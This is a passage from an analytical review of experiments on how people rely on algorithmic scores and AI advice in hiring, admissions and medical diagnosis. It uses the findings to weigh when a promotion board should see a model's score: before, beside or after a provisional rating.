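| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% | 14% |

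Participants followed the tool's severe bias about 90 percent of the time for high-status jobs and about 85 percent for low-status ones. With moderate bias, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from the tool's. A low opinion of the tool protected participants from its bias only in some cases. Those who called its recommendations poor were still about 45 percent less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when it severely favoured non-White candidates. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

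These results show strong reliance on the recommendations, but they are less clear evidence of automation bias. The candidates were about equally good, so a participant who used the recommendation to break a tie did not pass over a better candidate. The harm was in the racial pattern across many choices, and each participant saw only one severely biased set, so even a careful reader could hardly have noticed the pattern.

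The task Wilson's participants did is closer to a board's gray zone, where totals are nearly equal, than to its first round of scoring. If the file gives a member little reason to prefer one record to another, even a weak score could decide the vote. But a board member has a much fuller file than Wilson's participants had, and several members vote on each record.

### When the advice is wrong

Experiments from before 2025 tested whether people would follow a recommendation that led to a worse decision. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, gave 694 French professionals involved in recruitment a job description and two short résumés. One candidate fitted the job and the other was clearly weaker. Some participants saw no recommendation. The others saw one from an algorithm or the head of a recruitment agency, and it favoured either the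 better or the weaker candidate.

Without a recommendation, 36 percent of participants ranked the weaker candidate first. The figure was 40 percent after a wrong recommendation from the human expert and 55 percent after a wrong one from the algorithm. Correct algorithmic advice widened the gap between the two candidates' ratings by only 0.09 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance, whereas wrong advice narrowed it by 0.74 points.

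The participants nevertheless said that they trusted the human expert more. Their stated trust was thus a poor guide to their behaviour.

Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux do not call the result automation bias. Over a third of the unaided participants also chose the weaker candidate, and some of the aided participants may have assumed that the algorithm had noticed something they had missed. That assumption is sensible if the tool is good, but each participant made only one choice and had no chance to learn whether it was.

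Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, had each participant make more decisions. In five experiments, 1,403 students and human resources (HR) staff judged whether each of 16 candidates met a list of criteria for a job in the car industry. Half of the candidates met them. Most participants also saw advice, which was right for 75 percent of the résumés. The table gives the share of correct decisions in four of the experiments.

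| Participants | Time per résumé | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 242 HR staff | 45 seconds | 68% | 71% | 56% |
| 370 students | 45 seconds | 68% | 73% | 58% |
| 328 students | 60 seconds | 71% | 78% | 61% |
| 143 students | No limit | 73% | 77% | 62% |

In the two 45-second experiments, the HR staff did about equally well whether the advice carried a human colleague's name or an AI system's. Neither more time nor explanations removed the harm from wrong advice. The researchers first tried explanations as coloured highlights on the résumé and then, in the fifth experiment, as bars showing how far the candidate met each criterion.

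The HR staff relied on the advice too much when it was wrong and too little when it was right. They followed wrong advice 44 percent of the time and overruled correct advice 29 percent of the time. Someone who copied every recommendation would have been right for 75 percent of the résumés, but staff who saw advice were right for only 67 or 68 percent, no better than staff who saw none.

Correct advice raised the HR staff's accuracy by about 3 points, and wrong advice lowered it by about 12. At those rates, advice would have to be right more than about four times in five to improve their accuracy overall. The rates would probably change with a better tool, though, because people adjust how closely they check the advice.

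### A better tool and a less careful reader

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people check less when a tool is more accurate. The paper models a recruiter who can either accept a tool's estimate or make the effort to find out the truth. Suppose that checking is worth the effort only if the chance of a mistake is above 10 percent. If a tool's estimate about a candidate is 85 percent likely to be right, the recruiter checks it and gets the answer right. If a better tool's estimate is 92 percent likely to be right, the recruiter accepts it without checking and is wrong 8 percent of the time. In this model, a moderately good tool can therefore lead to worse decisions than a poor one, although a perfect tool would not, because it makes no errors.

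In the model, effort always reveals the truth, but in practice it can seldom reveal how a captain will perform as a major. Dell'Acqua notes that the same tension would remain if effort only improved accuracy.

In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters, hired for the study, each judged 44 applications for a software job on mathematical ability alone. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so each had a right answer. Recruiters were randomly assigned to work alone or with a tool that was right about 75 percent, 85 percent or nearly 100 percent of the time. They knew their tool's accuracy and got feedback on the first 12 applications. The results in the table are for the other 32 and are adjusted for recruiters' characteristics.

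| Tool's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | 20 | 72% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 | 75% |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| Nearly 100% | 85% | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75 percent tool clearly spent longer on each application, about 11 seconds more than those with the 85 percent tool. The evidence that the 85 percent tool led to worse decisions is much weaker. The difference in correct decisions, 75 versus 74 percent, could easily be chance (p of about 0.5). Recruiters with the 75 percent tool scored higher only on a ten-point measure that also counted their confidence, and that result was borderline (p of 0.05 to 0.06).

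The larger loss came from overruling good advice. Recruiters with the 85 percent tool would have gained about 11 points by copying it every time, and those with the nearly perfect tool about 15. These results give an organisation little reason to make a score less accurate to keep its board alert. They also suggest that telling people how accurate a tool is and letting them practise with feedback won't ensure that they give it the right weight. Board members would have even less feedback, because nobody can tell them after a practice file how that officer will perform in ten years.

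### Which files people open

A ranking can affect a decision by changing whose file gets a careful reading. Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, built a clickable dashboard with an AI ranking of job applicants. Participants chose how much information to open about each applicant and could then adjust the ranking. They paid more attention to applicants near the top.

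Participants who looked at all the applicants about equally often tended to search more thoroughly and made better selections, while those who hardly searched beyond the ranking made poor ones. Neither stressing participants' responsibility for the decision nor explaining the AI's possible shortcomings changed the relationship between how evenly people searched and how well they selected.

Participants chose how to search, so this earlier study can't show that covering the list evenly caused the better selections. Careful people may both search more and judge better. Paying extra attention to the top of a list is also reasonable if the ranking is at least somewhat accurate and the job has only one opening.

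Spending extra time on the top-ranked candidates makes less sense for a board with 100 places, because those candidates will probably be selected anyway and the time would be more useful near the selection line. An Air Force board member has to score every record, so a ranking couldn't lead them to skip one, but it could still change how they divide their time across a day of two-minute readings.

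### Scores without a recommendation

Wilson's participants saw recommended candidates, and Cecil's saw a verdict on each résumé. An earlier field experiment gives some reason to doubt that a bare number would have less influence. For *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (2024), Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci advertised a real web developer job and had 507 people in the US technology industry rate the applicants from 0 to 100. About 84 percent of the evaluators had experience with hiring decisions. Each evaluator rated four applicants, knowing that the ratings would help decide who was hired.

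One group of evaluators saw the applicants' interview answers and a short profile with a first name. A second group saw the same material plus a score out of 100 from a commercial AI tool. A third saw no names and no scores. The average rating was 73 in the first group and 56 in the second. The tool's average was 31, so seeing its scores seems to have moved the evaluators' average about 40 percent of the way towards the tool's. This is similar to a weight of advice of 0.4 for the group as a whole. Each evaluator rated an applicant only once, so the data can't show how far any individual moved.

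Only 8 percent of the evaluators' ratings were within 5 points of the tool's score, so checking only for matching numbers would have missed most of the tool's influence.

A drop in everyone's ratings doesn't necessarily change who is selected, because an order of merit depends on how candidates compare. The drop would matter if a board rated some candidates with scores and others without, then put them all on one list. In this experiment the ratings were also more spread out with AI scores. The middle half ran from 37 to 77, compared with 64 to 85 without them.

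Avery and colleagues, who mainly studied gender, found that evaluators who saw names but no AI scores rated men 2.9 points higher than women on average. With the scores, the gap was 1.1 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. It also disappeared when evaluators saw no names. The tool gave men and women similar scores. The gap shrank most among evaluators who believed men are better at web development.

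The evidence only partly supports the claim that the AI scores closed the gap. The gap with scores differed significantly from the gap without them at the 90th percentile of ratings (p = 0.02), but not on average (p = 0.22). Still, the result fits with Wilson's. People's ratings can take on a tool's balance as well as its bias, so an organisation needs to know what goes into a score before it can say whether relying on it does harm.

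### A trial with 19,545 college applications

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with admissions officers doing their normal work at a highly selective US university during the 2022 admissions cycle. The university had stopped requiring standardized tests during the pandemic, applications were rising, and its officers had little time. It wanted a score that would help them decide where to focus and avoid overlooking strong applicants.

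The researchers built two models that predicted admission from grades, courses, essays, activities and other parts of the application. They trained one on the previous year's decisions and the other on the previous two years'. Each model's output appeared as a decile from 1 to 10, where 10 meant the highest predicted chance of admission. The models were about equally accurate overall, but for 73.2 percent of applicants they gave different deciles.

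This disagreement made an ethical experiment possible. Both scores were defensible, so the researchers chose at random which one the officers saw. Deliberately showing them an unfairly low score would have harmed applicants. The officers did not know which model had produced the score they saw.

The quantity that Lee and colleagues set out to measure is algorithmic sensitivity. It is the average change in the chance of a favourable decision when the decision-maker sees a more favourable score for the same person. Let *Y* be 1 if the university admits an applicant and 0 if it does not, and let *H* and *L* be the higher and lower of that applicant's two scores. Then

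algorithmic sensitivity = average of [*Y*(*H*) − *Y*(*L*)]

If officers would admit 40 percent of a group after seeing the higher scores and 30 percent after seeing the lower ones, algorithmic sensitivity is 0.10. Measuring it doesn't require knowing which applicants deserved admission, so it would also work for promotion boards.

Nobody can observe the same application under both scores, but random assignment makes the two groups comparable on average. The table covers the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed. Differences and standard errors are in percentage points and were calculated before rounding.

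| Model with the higher score | Applicants | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one year | 7,166 | 4.48% | 4.20% | +0.29 | 0.48 |
| Trained on two years | 7,139 | 4.27% | 3.71% | +0.56 | 0.46 |
| Both combined | 14,305 | 4.38% | 3.96% | +0.42 | 0.33 |

The combined estimate is small and statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.21), with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.2 to +1.1 points. If officers had decided mainly by the number on the screen, applicants with the higher score would have had a clear advantage. The trial therefore rules out the near-copying that Wilson's participants showed.

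A moderate effect remains possible. The university admitted 5.44 percent of applicants in the trial, so a rise of 1.1 percentage points would increase admissions by a fifth. Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, officers who saw the lower score admitted just under 4 percent, so the same rise would be an increase of more than a quarter. In a pool of 14,305, it would mean about 150 more admissions, if the class had room for them.

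In nearly half of the disagreements, the two scores also differed by only one decile. Officers could have given the score considerable weight while treating a 5 and a 6 as nearly the same. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish this from officers giving the score little weight.

The researchers also tested whether the effect grew with the size of the disagreement and concluded that it did not. But the published breakdown contains an error. When the one-year model's score was higher by three deciles, the university admitted 5.3 percent of applicants whose officers saw the higher score and 1.6 percent of those whose officers saw the lower one. By the study's definition, that is an effect of +3.7 percentage points. The table lists it as −3.7 and also reverses the sign for all the other gap sizes in the same half of the sample.

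With the signs corrected, the average effect is about 0.2 points for gaps of one or two deciles and 1.0 point for gaps of three to six, with a standard error of about 0.5 for the larger gaps. The difference between these averages could well be due to chance, and the results for individual gap sizes still vary irregularly. The overall estimate of 0.42 doesn't change, but the breakdown is weaker evidence against an effect of large score differences than the paper suggests.

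The same reversal affects the study's check on applicants who got a 9 or 10 from at least one model. These applicants matter most because they had a realistic chance of admission, whereas most applicants in the middle deciles would have been rejected with either score. The study reports an average effect of −0.5 points for this group, but the admission rates in its table give about +0.5. The standard error is about 1 point, so this check can't exclude a meaningful effect near the selection line. A board that promotes most of the officers it considers would have many more candidates with a realistic chance than this university did.

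The trial also can't show what would have happened without a score, because officers saw one for every applicant and only its value varied. If seeing any score made officers read files less closely or in a different order, it would have affected both groups in the same way, and comparing them would not have revealed the effect.

Lee and colleagues observe that admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score. This is not good evidence that the scores influenced decisions, though the researchers take it as a sign that they did. The models predicted admission from much of the same material that the officers read, so their scores would have tracked admissions even if nobody had looked at them.

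### Why the admissions officers behaved differently

Part of the contrast comes from what the experiments measured. Cecil's participants saw a verdict of suitable or unsuitable, and those in Wilson's severe condition saw recommendations for everyone from one group and nobody from the other. The admissions officers typically saw one of two scores a decile or two apart. An officer and a recruiter who rely on algorithmic advice to the same degree could therefore show a small effect in an admissions experiment and a large one in a recruitment experiment.

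Scores do not always lose influence when people use them in real institutions. Lee and colleagues cite a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where higher risk scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, although judges used the scores less over time. But they also cite a randomized trial in which giving judges a pretrial risk score had little overall effect on their decisions.

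The remaining explanations concern the people, the files and the tool. Researchers have not directly tested any of them by changing only the feature in question and measuring algorithmic sensitivity.

| Possible explanation | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Officers are experts | Partly examined by comparing more and less experienced people; results conflict |
| Their decisions have real consequences | Untested; no experiment here varied the stakes |
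| Their files are richer | Untested; Cecil and colleagues varied reading time, but not the amount of evidence |
| They know the tool better | Untested; Dell’Acqua gave all the recruiters practice, so there was no comparison without it |
| The score has a smaller role | Untested; no experiment here varied the role while keeping the score the same |

There is poor evidence that expertise explains how people respond to a score, although boards will find that explanation the most attractive. Cecil's HR staff followed wrong advice about as readily as students did, though they averaged only three years' experience. In Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux's experiment, more experienced recruiters were somewhat more likely to follow the algorithm to the weaker candidate. In Avery's study, by contrast, evaluators who had hired web developers before departed further from the AI score. Dell'Acqua found that experienced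 recruiters benefited more from the weakest tool but less from the nearly perfect one, which suggests that they generally tend to rely on their own judgment and have no special skill at spotting errors.

These comparisons mostly concern general hiring experience. An admissions officer who has read thousands of applications to one university has more specific knowledge, as does a colonel who has held the jobs described in a captain's file. That knowledge might better protect them from relying too much on a score, but no experiment described here tested its effect separately.

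High stakes may make people more careful, but they could also make a score more appealing as a way to justify a decision that might go wrong. Avery's evaluators knew that their ratings could affect a real hire, and the AI scores still seem to have changed those ratings a lot. But the evaluators had no continuing responsibility for the result and would never work with the person hired.

A richer file seems a more promising explanation. Admissions officers had essays and recommendation letters. The models never saw the letters, so the officers had independent grounds for disagreeing with the score. Wilson's participants had brief résumés that the researchers had deliberately made hard to tell apart. A promotion file is closer to the admissions file in content, but a board member with two minutes to read it may get no further than a few prominent fields.

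Before the trial, the university had used an earlier scoring tool based largely on standardized tests, so its officers may already have learned to treat such scores as rough guides. A board seeing its first algorithmic score would not have learned to do this.

The score's role may matter most, because it is the easiest feature for an organisation to change. The university presented its deciles as a coarse guide to where officers should look. No applicant advanced or was eliminated because of the score alone, and nobody asked the officers to convert it into a rating. If an organisation tells board members to weigh a score when they vote, it gives the score a larger role than it had in this trial, so the trial is not evidence that the score will have little effect there.

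## Choosing when to show the score

In most of the hiring experiments described so far, the advice appeared together with the candidate's details. An organisation that gives its board a score can choose another moment. It has three main options:

- Score before the file: the member sees the score, then opens the file.
- Score beside the file: both are on the screen from the start, and the member looks at them in any order.
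- Score after a provisional rating: the member reads the file and records a rating, then sees the score and either keeps the rating or revises it.

The suggestion by Gelder and colleagues that members get the measures late in the review comes close to the third option.

No experiment described here compared the first option with the second. The difference may be small, because a number takes a second to read and a file takes two minutes, so most members will probably look at a score beside the file before they have read much else. Below, an "early" score means one shown in either of these ways, and a "late" score means one shown after a provisional rating.

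### How an early score changes the reading

Suppose a captain's file comes with a score of 8 out of 10, and a board member who read the file without the score would give it a 5. Seeing the score early could raise the member's rating in three ways.

One effect of showing the score first is anchoring. A member who starts from a score of 8 and adjusts down stops as soon as the rating seems plausible. If anything from 4 to 6 would look reasonable for the file, that member stops near 6, while a member who hasn't seen a score is more likely to end up in the middle. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this pattern in 1974 and found it even when the starting value had nothing to do with the question.

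The score can also change what a member looks for. A member who sees an 8 may read the file to find out why the captain scored an 8, and so take a superlative in one evaluation as the explanation and a lukewarm sentence in the next as an exception. With two minutes for each file, members may read only the passages they look for first.

Finally, the member may put in less effort because the score seems to have settled the matter. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent less time on each application when they had a more accurate tool. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect. In one comparison, people without advice declined to give a judgment in 35 percent of cases, compared with 1 percent for those with AI advice. Even when they were paid for accuracy, people with advice declined in only 7 percent of cases. Some of this drop is sensible because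 advice can reduce uncertainty, but it also occurred when the advice was wrong. A board member who sees a score early may therefore not notice that the file is too thin to support a confident rating.

More reading time might help with the last problem, but probably not with anchoring, which can affect careful readers too. The students in Cecil's study did worse with wrong advice even when they had no time limit.

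### Counting the score twice

An early score does the most damage when someone later combines it with the member's rating. For the same captain, the organisation wants the score of 8 and the member's independent rating of 5 to count equally, which would give 6.5. But seeing the score first raises the member's rating to 6.2, and averaging that with 8 gives 7.1. This result is 2.1 points above the independent rating, out of a 3-point gap, so the score has an effective weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5.

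The general formula is short. Let *d* be the fraction of the distance that the reading drifts towards the score, and *w* the weight that the organisation then gives the score. The effective weight is

1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *w*)

In the example, *d* is 1.2 / 3, or 0.4, and *w* is 0.5, which gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The table shows how quickly drift inflates a weight.

| Drift towards the score | Effective weight if 0.2 was intended | Effective weight if 0.5 was intended |
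|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

When members drift towards the score, its weight rises above what was intended, and the proportional increase is largest when the intended weight is small. Under the earlier idea of a sixth ballot, the score has a nominal weight of one-sixth. If all five members have seen the score and drifted 0.4 of the way towards it, its effective weight is 1 − 0.6 × 5/6, or one half.

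If the organisation knew that the drift was 0.4, it could lower the nominal weight to 0.17 and get the intended weight of 0.5. But nobody recorded the 5, so nobody knows the drift, and it will differ between members and between files. If the drift is larger than the intended weight, even a nominal weight of zero leaves the score with too much influence.

Drift is sometimes reasonable. A phrase like "solid performer" can be praise or a polite warning, and a high score from an accurate model makes it more likely that the writer meant praise. A member who reads the phrase that way has used the score sensibly. But the member's judgment then already reflects the score, so a formula that adds the score to that judgment counts it twice.

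### Why people may ignore a late score

A provisional rating prevents this drift, because the member records the 5 before seeing the 8. But by the time the score arrives, the member has reasons in mind for the 5 and no comparable reasons for the 8. Changing the rating means reopening a finished file and accepting that the first reading was wrong, while keeping it takes no work.

People are less likely to switch to an AI system's answer when they are confident in their own, according to *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 27 people solved visual puzzles, rated their confidence on a five-point scale, and then saw the answer of an AI system they knew was right about 76 percent of the time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 percent to only 49.8 percent after they saw the system's answers, although copying it every time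 would have brought them to roughly 76 percent. Each extra point of initial confidence went with about 42 percent lower odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer.

In a second experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the AI's answer appeared beside the puzzle from the start. The AI was right on 60 percent of the puzzles, and the groups that saw its answers scored between 53.5 and 60.5 percent, close to what they would have scored by copying them. The two experiments used different people and puzzles, so the comparison only weakly suggests that showing the answer late caused the shortfall in the first experiment.

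Late advice can also carry a lot of weight. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast, saw one recommendation and then revised. Across all rounds, they gave a weight of 0.65 to advice from a company's AI system and 0.55 to advice from either a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The figure for the company's system is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval 0.42 to 0.79). The weights were lower when calculated for each revision and then averaged, at 0.41 for the personal assistant and 0.44 for the expert. The higher figures come from a method in which rounds with a large gap between forecast and advice count for more, so people may have moved proportionally further in those rounds.

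These results probably differ partly because the answers took different forms. A forecaster can move halfway towards the advice, but someone solving a puzzle can only keep an answer or abandon it. A rating from 6 to 10 in half points is more like a forecast, so an Air Force board member can adjust to a late score more easily than Cohen's participants could. A Navy board member who must vote 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0 has fewer ways to adjust partially, and a final vote to select or reject allows no partial adjustment.

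### What happened when researchers changed the order

The experiment that most resembled a selection board took place in a German laboratory, where 122 people, most of them students, played hiring managers for a telecommunications company. In each of five rounds, they chose one of six applicants for a sales job after listening to recordings of about a minute each. An automated system ranked two applicants as A, two as B and two as C. One group saw the ranking before the recordings, another saw it after making an initial choice, and a third never saw it.

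The order made no detectable difference to how well participants chose or how long they took. But the experiment was unlikely to detect one. The ranking was always right, so following it blindly was harmless, and by the fourth round nearly everyone was choosing an A applicant anyway.

It did find that participants who saw the ranking late were more satisfied with their decisions and gained more confidence in their ability to select staff. Perceived responsibility for the decision did not differ significantly between the groups. The late ranking confirmed the initial choice in 84 percent of cases, and participants may have taken this as a sign that they had chosen well. A late score could therefore be easier to introduce to a board, but it could also make members overconfident, because a score based on the same file can repeat the reader's mistake.

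Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied working professionals in *Who Goes First?*. They gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and asked which of 33 possible findings, or signs of disease, were present in each. An AI tool gave its confidence in every finding and flagged those at 60 percent or more. Eleven radiologists saw the tool's output beside the image, while the other eight recorded provisional answers before seeing it and could then revise them. The last two rows of the table cover only findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, where it is clearest whether the tool was right.

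| | AI beside the image | AI after a provisional answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI on all findings | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The difference in overall agreement looks tiny because most findings were absent, and those were easy to agree on. The difference on flagged findings is more informative but less certain (p = 0.07 in a one-sided test). Comparing findings just below and just above the tool's 60 percent threshold for flagging a finding gives stronger evidence. When the AI was beside the image, radiologists reported 20 percent of the findings just below the threshold and 48 percent of those just above it. Radiologists who had answered first reported 25 and 40 percent. The tool's confidence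 hardly differed between the two sets of findings, so much of the jump must come from the flag itself. The jump was clearly larger when the flag appeared early.

Radiologists who had recorded an answer first thus agreed less with the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong. Their accuracy was about 2 points lower when it was right and about 4 points higher when it was wrong. If those estimates were exact, showing the AI's output late would give better results only if the AI was wrong more than a third of the time. This tool was right on 94 percent of findings, more often than the radiologists, so showing its output early helped slightly overall. A score that predicts an officer's performance years ahead will be much less accurate, so the argument for showing it late is stronger, though the estimates are too rough to supply a cut-off.

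Radiologists who saw the AI's output after answering almost never changed their answers. They revised 70 of 10,560, and those 70 were about 5 percent of the cases in which they had first disagreed with the AI. At that rate, showing a score late has nearly the same effect as not showing it. They also rated the AI as less useful than the group that saw its output early did. The early group asked for a colleague's opinion more often when they disagreed with the AI, so showing a score early may sometimes prompt caution as well as agreement.

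Both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds on an image, but times varied so much between people that the study could have missed a moderate difference. Showing the AI's flags early mainly affected findings that were not urgent. Radiologists reported 76 percent of these flagged findings when the AI was beside the image and 65 percent when it came afterwards. For critical findings, the figures were 67 and 65 percent. Fogliato and colleagues chose this breakdown after seeing their results, so the pattern still needs testing. It would be consistent with people looking for themselves when they think a case matters. Every file matters in a promotion board, but someone reading the 180th file of the day may not feel that it does.

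### Relying on the score in the right cases

A board member who rarely agrees with the score may be using sound independent judgment or ignoring good advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to tell which. Suppose that a member and a score disagree about 20 candidates, and that the score is the better guide for 12 of them. A member who follows the score for only 4 relies on it too little. A member who follows it for 12, but mostly for candidates on whom their own judgment was better, relies on it the right amount and still decides badly.

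To measure this, Guo and colleagues compare three results:

- *R* is the best average result that anyone could get by choosing, case by case, between the person's own answer and the AI's.
- *R*ᵐ is the best result available to someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the person did.
- *B* is the result that the person actually got.

The gap *R* − *R*ᵐ is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little, which they call reliance loss. The gap *R*ᵐ − *B* is the loss from following the AI in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. They divide both by the largest improvement that combining the two sources could give over the better one alone.

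Guo and colleagues applied this to an earlier online experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some saw the AI's prediction with the defendant's profile, and others saw it only after giving their own answer. The original researchers had found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. In the reanalysis, people who answered first had a smaller reliance loss because the amount they relied on the AI was closer to the right level. Their discrimination loss was slightly larger, so they were no better at telling when the AI's prediction was better than their own.

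This is the most useful of the order results for designing a procedure, although the comparison is somewhat uncertain because the method requires each person's unaided answer, and people who saw the AI's prediction with the profile never recorded one. If the result holds for boards, a provisional rating will help with how much members rely on the score, but not with deciding for which candidates to rely on it. For that, they need some reason to think the score is strong or weak for a particular candidate, such as a note that the model's training data included few similar careers.

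### A summary placed before or after its source

A score is a kind of summary, and people may need a summary less once they have read the original. Wang, Goyal and colleagues tested this in *First Impressions* (2026) with 278 US adults who judged four products from Amazon. Each participant first rated a product from its description. They then saw an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews, in either order, and rated the product again after the summary and after the reviews. The researchers had rewritten the summaries to be wholly positive or wholly negative, so a summary could contradict the reviews.

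The summary moved people's opinion of the product by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 when it came after. The reviews moved opinion by similar amounts whether they came first or second. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews.

Wang and colleagues describe this as anchoring on whatever came first, but their measure doesn't quite establish that. It records how much people changed their ratings immediately after seeing each source, and people who have only a product description have good reason to change them more than people who have also read four reviews. The analysis doesn't compare final ratings under the two orders, so it doesn't show how much of an early summary's influence remained after people read the reviews. Reviews still moved people who had seen the summary, which is mildly reassuring for a board whose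 members go on to read the file, but less so for a member who sees a high score and skims.

Participants also misjudged what had influenced them. In about 28 percent of cases, the summary moved them more than the reviews did, but they ranked the reviews as more helpful. The reverse happened in about 5 percent. Helpfulness and influence aren't quite the same, but the imbalance is a reason not to decide when to show the score by asking members whether an early score affects them.

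### When an early score pushes people away

Seeing advice early can make people less likely to stick close to it, contrary to what the evidence above suggests. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015) found this in five studies reported in *Pushing away from representative advice*. When the advice was a typical estimate, the median from a separate group, people who saw it first were less likely to give an answer close to it than people who had made their own estimate first.

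The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes two of the experiments. In one, 605 people guessed the age of a person in a photograph, with a bonus for coming within three years. Half saw another person's supposed guess before seeing the photograph, and half saw it after making their own guess. Those who saw it first trusted it less and settled on an answer somewhat above or below it. In another, people who saw advice first were also more likely to look for further cues, the opposite of the reduced effort described earlier.

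Guessing a person's age from a photograph shows why this can happen. If the advice is 40, someone who sees it first may ask whether the person looks older or younger than 40, and can find some reason in nearly every face to say 38 or 43. Someone who has already guessed 40 sees the advice as confirmation and keeps that guess.

People can both push away from advice and anchor on it, because the two terms describe different comparisons. If the advice is 60 years and most people would guess 40 by themselves, an answer of 50 is ten years away from the advice but also ten years closer to it than their own guess would have been. In an experiment with 1,232 people, some received advice that was far too high or too low. Those who saw it before guessing stayed too near it. People who guessed first were more accurate with both good and bad advice, though either order was better than no advice.

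The advice in these studies came from people, the task took seconds, and guessing an age differs greatly from judging a career. Still, the results weaken the main argument for showing an accurate score early, which is that members will make full use of it. Some may treat it as a claim to dispute. The radiologists in Fogliato's study followed correct advice more when it came early, so the evidence conflicts. In both sets of results, wrong advice does more harm when people see it first.

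### Time pressure

Board members work fast, which may make them rely more on a score. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

The researchers modelled each final estimate as a mixture of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. These figures probably overstate the AI's influence, because an expert who ignored it would still tend to give higher estimates where it did, as both are assessing the same cells. No group made a second estimate without the AI, so the study can't separate this overlap from real influence. The increase under time pressure is better supported, since a separate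 measure of reliance also rose, from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017).

The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The results look less favourable around the 25 percent mark, which decides whether a sample is suitable for one kind of genetic test. In 38 of the 560 assessments (7 percent), an expert moved from the correct side of that line to the wrong side with the AI, and in 29 an expert moved the other way. The difference could easily be chance, but a selection board also has to draw a line, and a score can bring its ratings closer to the truth on average without improving its choices at that line.

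Everyone in this study saw the AI beside the image, so it didn't test whether a provisional estimate would have reduced the AI's influence. It suggests that an organisation that allows two minutes per file should expect an early score to have more influence than it would in a slower process. Ten seconds for an image is a stricter limit than two minutes for a file, but a promotion file contains far more to read.

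### Interviewers, examiners and the order of evidence

Medical schools and hospitals have faced the timing question for decades, because interviewers often have an applicant's exam results in front of them. The concern is the same double counting. If seeing a high exam mark leads an interviewer to rate the applicant more kindly, the final ranking counts the exam both directly and through the interview rating.

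*Residency selection*, by Smilen, Funai and Bianco, compares two years of interviews in a hospital training programme. In the first year, interviewers received the whole application. In the second, they received it without the applicant's national licensing exam scores. In both years, they had to rate applicants only on their impressions of the interview. A promotion board could easily copy this design, but applicants and interviewers also differ between years, so a comparison within one year would better isolate the effect of showing the scores.

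Another study of residency interviews compared interviewers who knew applicants' exam scores with interviewers who did not. Interview ratings correlated modestly with exam scores when interviewers knew the scores, and not at all when they didn't. The informed ratings also correlated more strongly with an applicant's place on the programme's final list (0.49 compared with 0.36). This may not be because informed interviewers judged better. If the programme also weighed exam scores when it drew up the list, ratings influenced by those scores would match the list more closely anyway.

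If members of a hiring panel or admissions committee see the score before the interview, it can influence their questions as well as their ratings. A candidate with a low score may get harder questions, and weaker answers to them would then seem to confirm the score. Members can avoid this by rating both the file and the interview before they see the score.

Forensic scientists have turned a similar idea into a formal procedure called linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner studies the print from the crime scene and documents its features before looking at the suspect's print. Otherwise, the suspect's print might lead the examiner to expect certain features and find them in a smudged print. The examiner can revise the first analysis afterwards but must record the change.

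The comparison with forensic examination gives boards more reason to record revised ratings than to distrust them. An examiner who finds new features in a smudged print after seeing the suspect's print has probably been biased by it, but a board member who raises a rating after seeing a good score may be using the score as the organisation intended. Boards should therefore record revisions without treating every one as a lapse.

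### How candidates may see the order

Candidates can object to a procedure even if it selects the right people. In two experiments in *Who should be first?* (Jiang, Qin and colleagues, 2023), people judged a two-stage process in which an AI system made the decision at one stage and a person made it at the other. One experiment, with 134 US employees, was about hiring interviews, and the other was about promotion. Participants saw the process as fairer when the AI came first and the person last. They thought that the final stage carried more power and that an AI was less fit to hold that power. The order mattered less when they believed the AI was capable.

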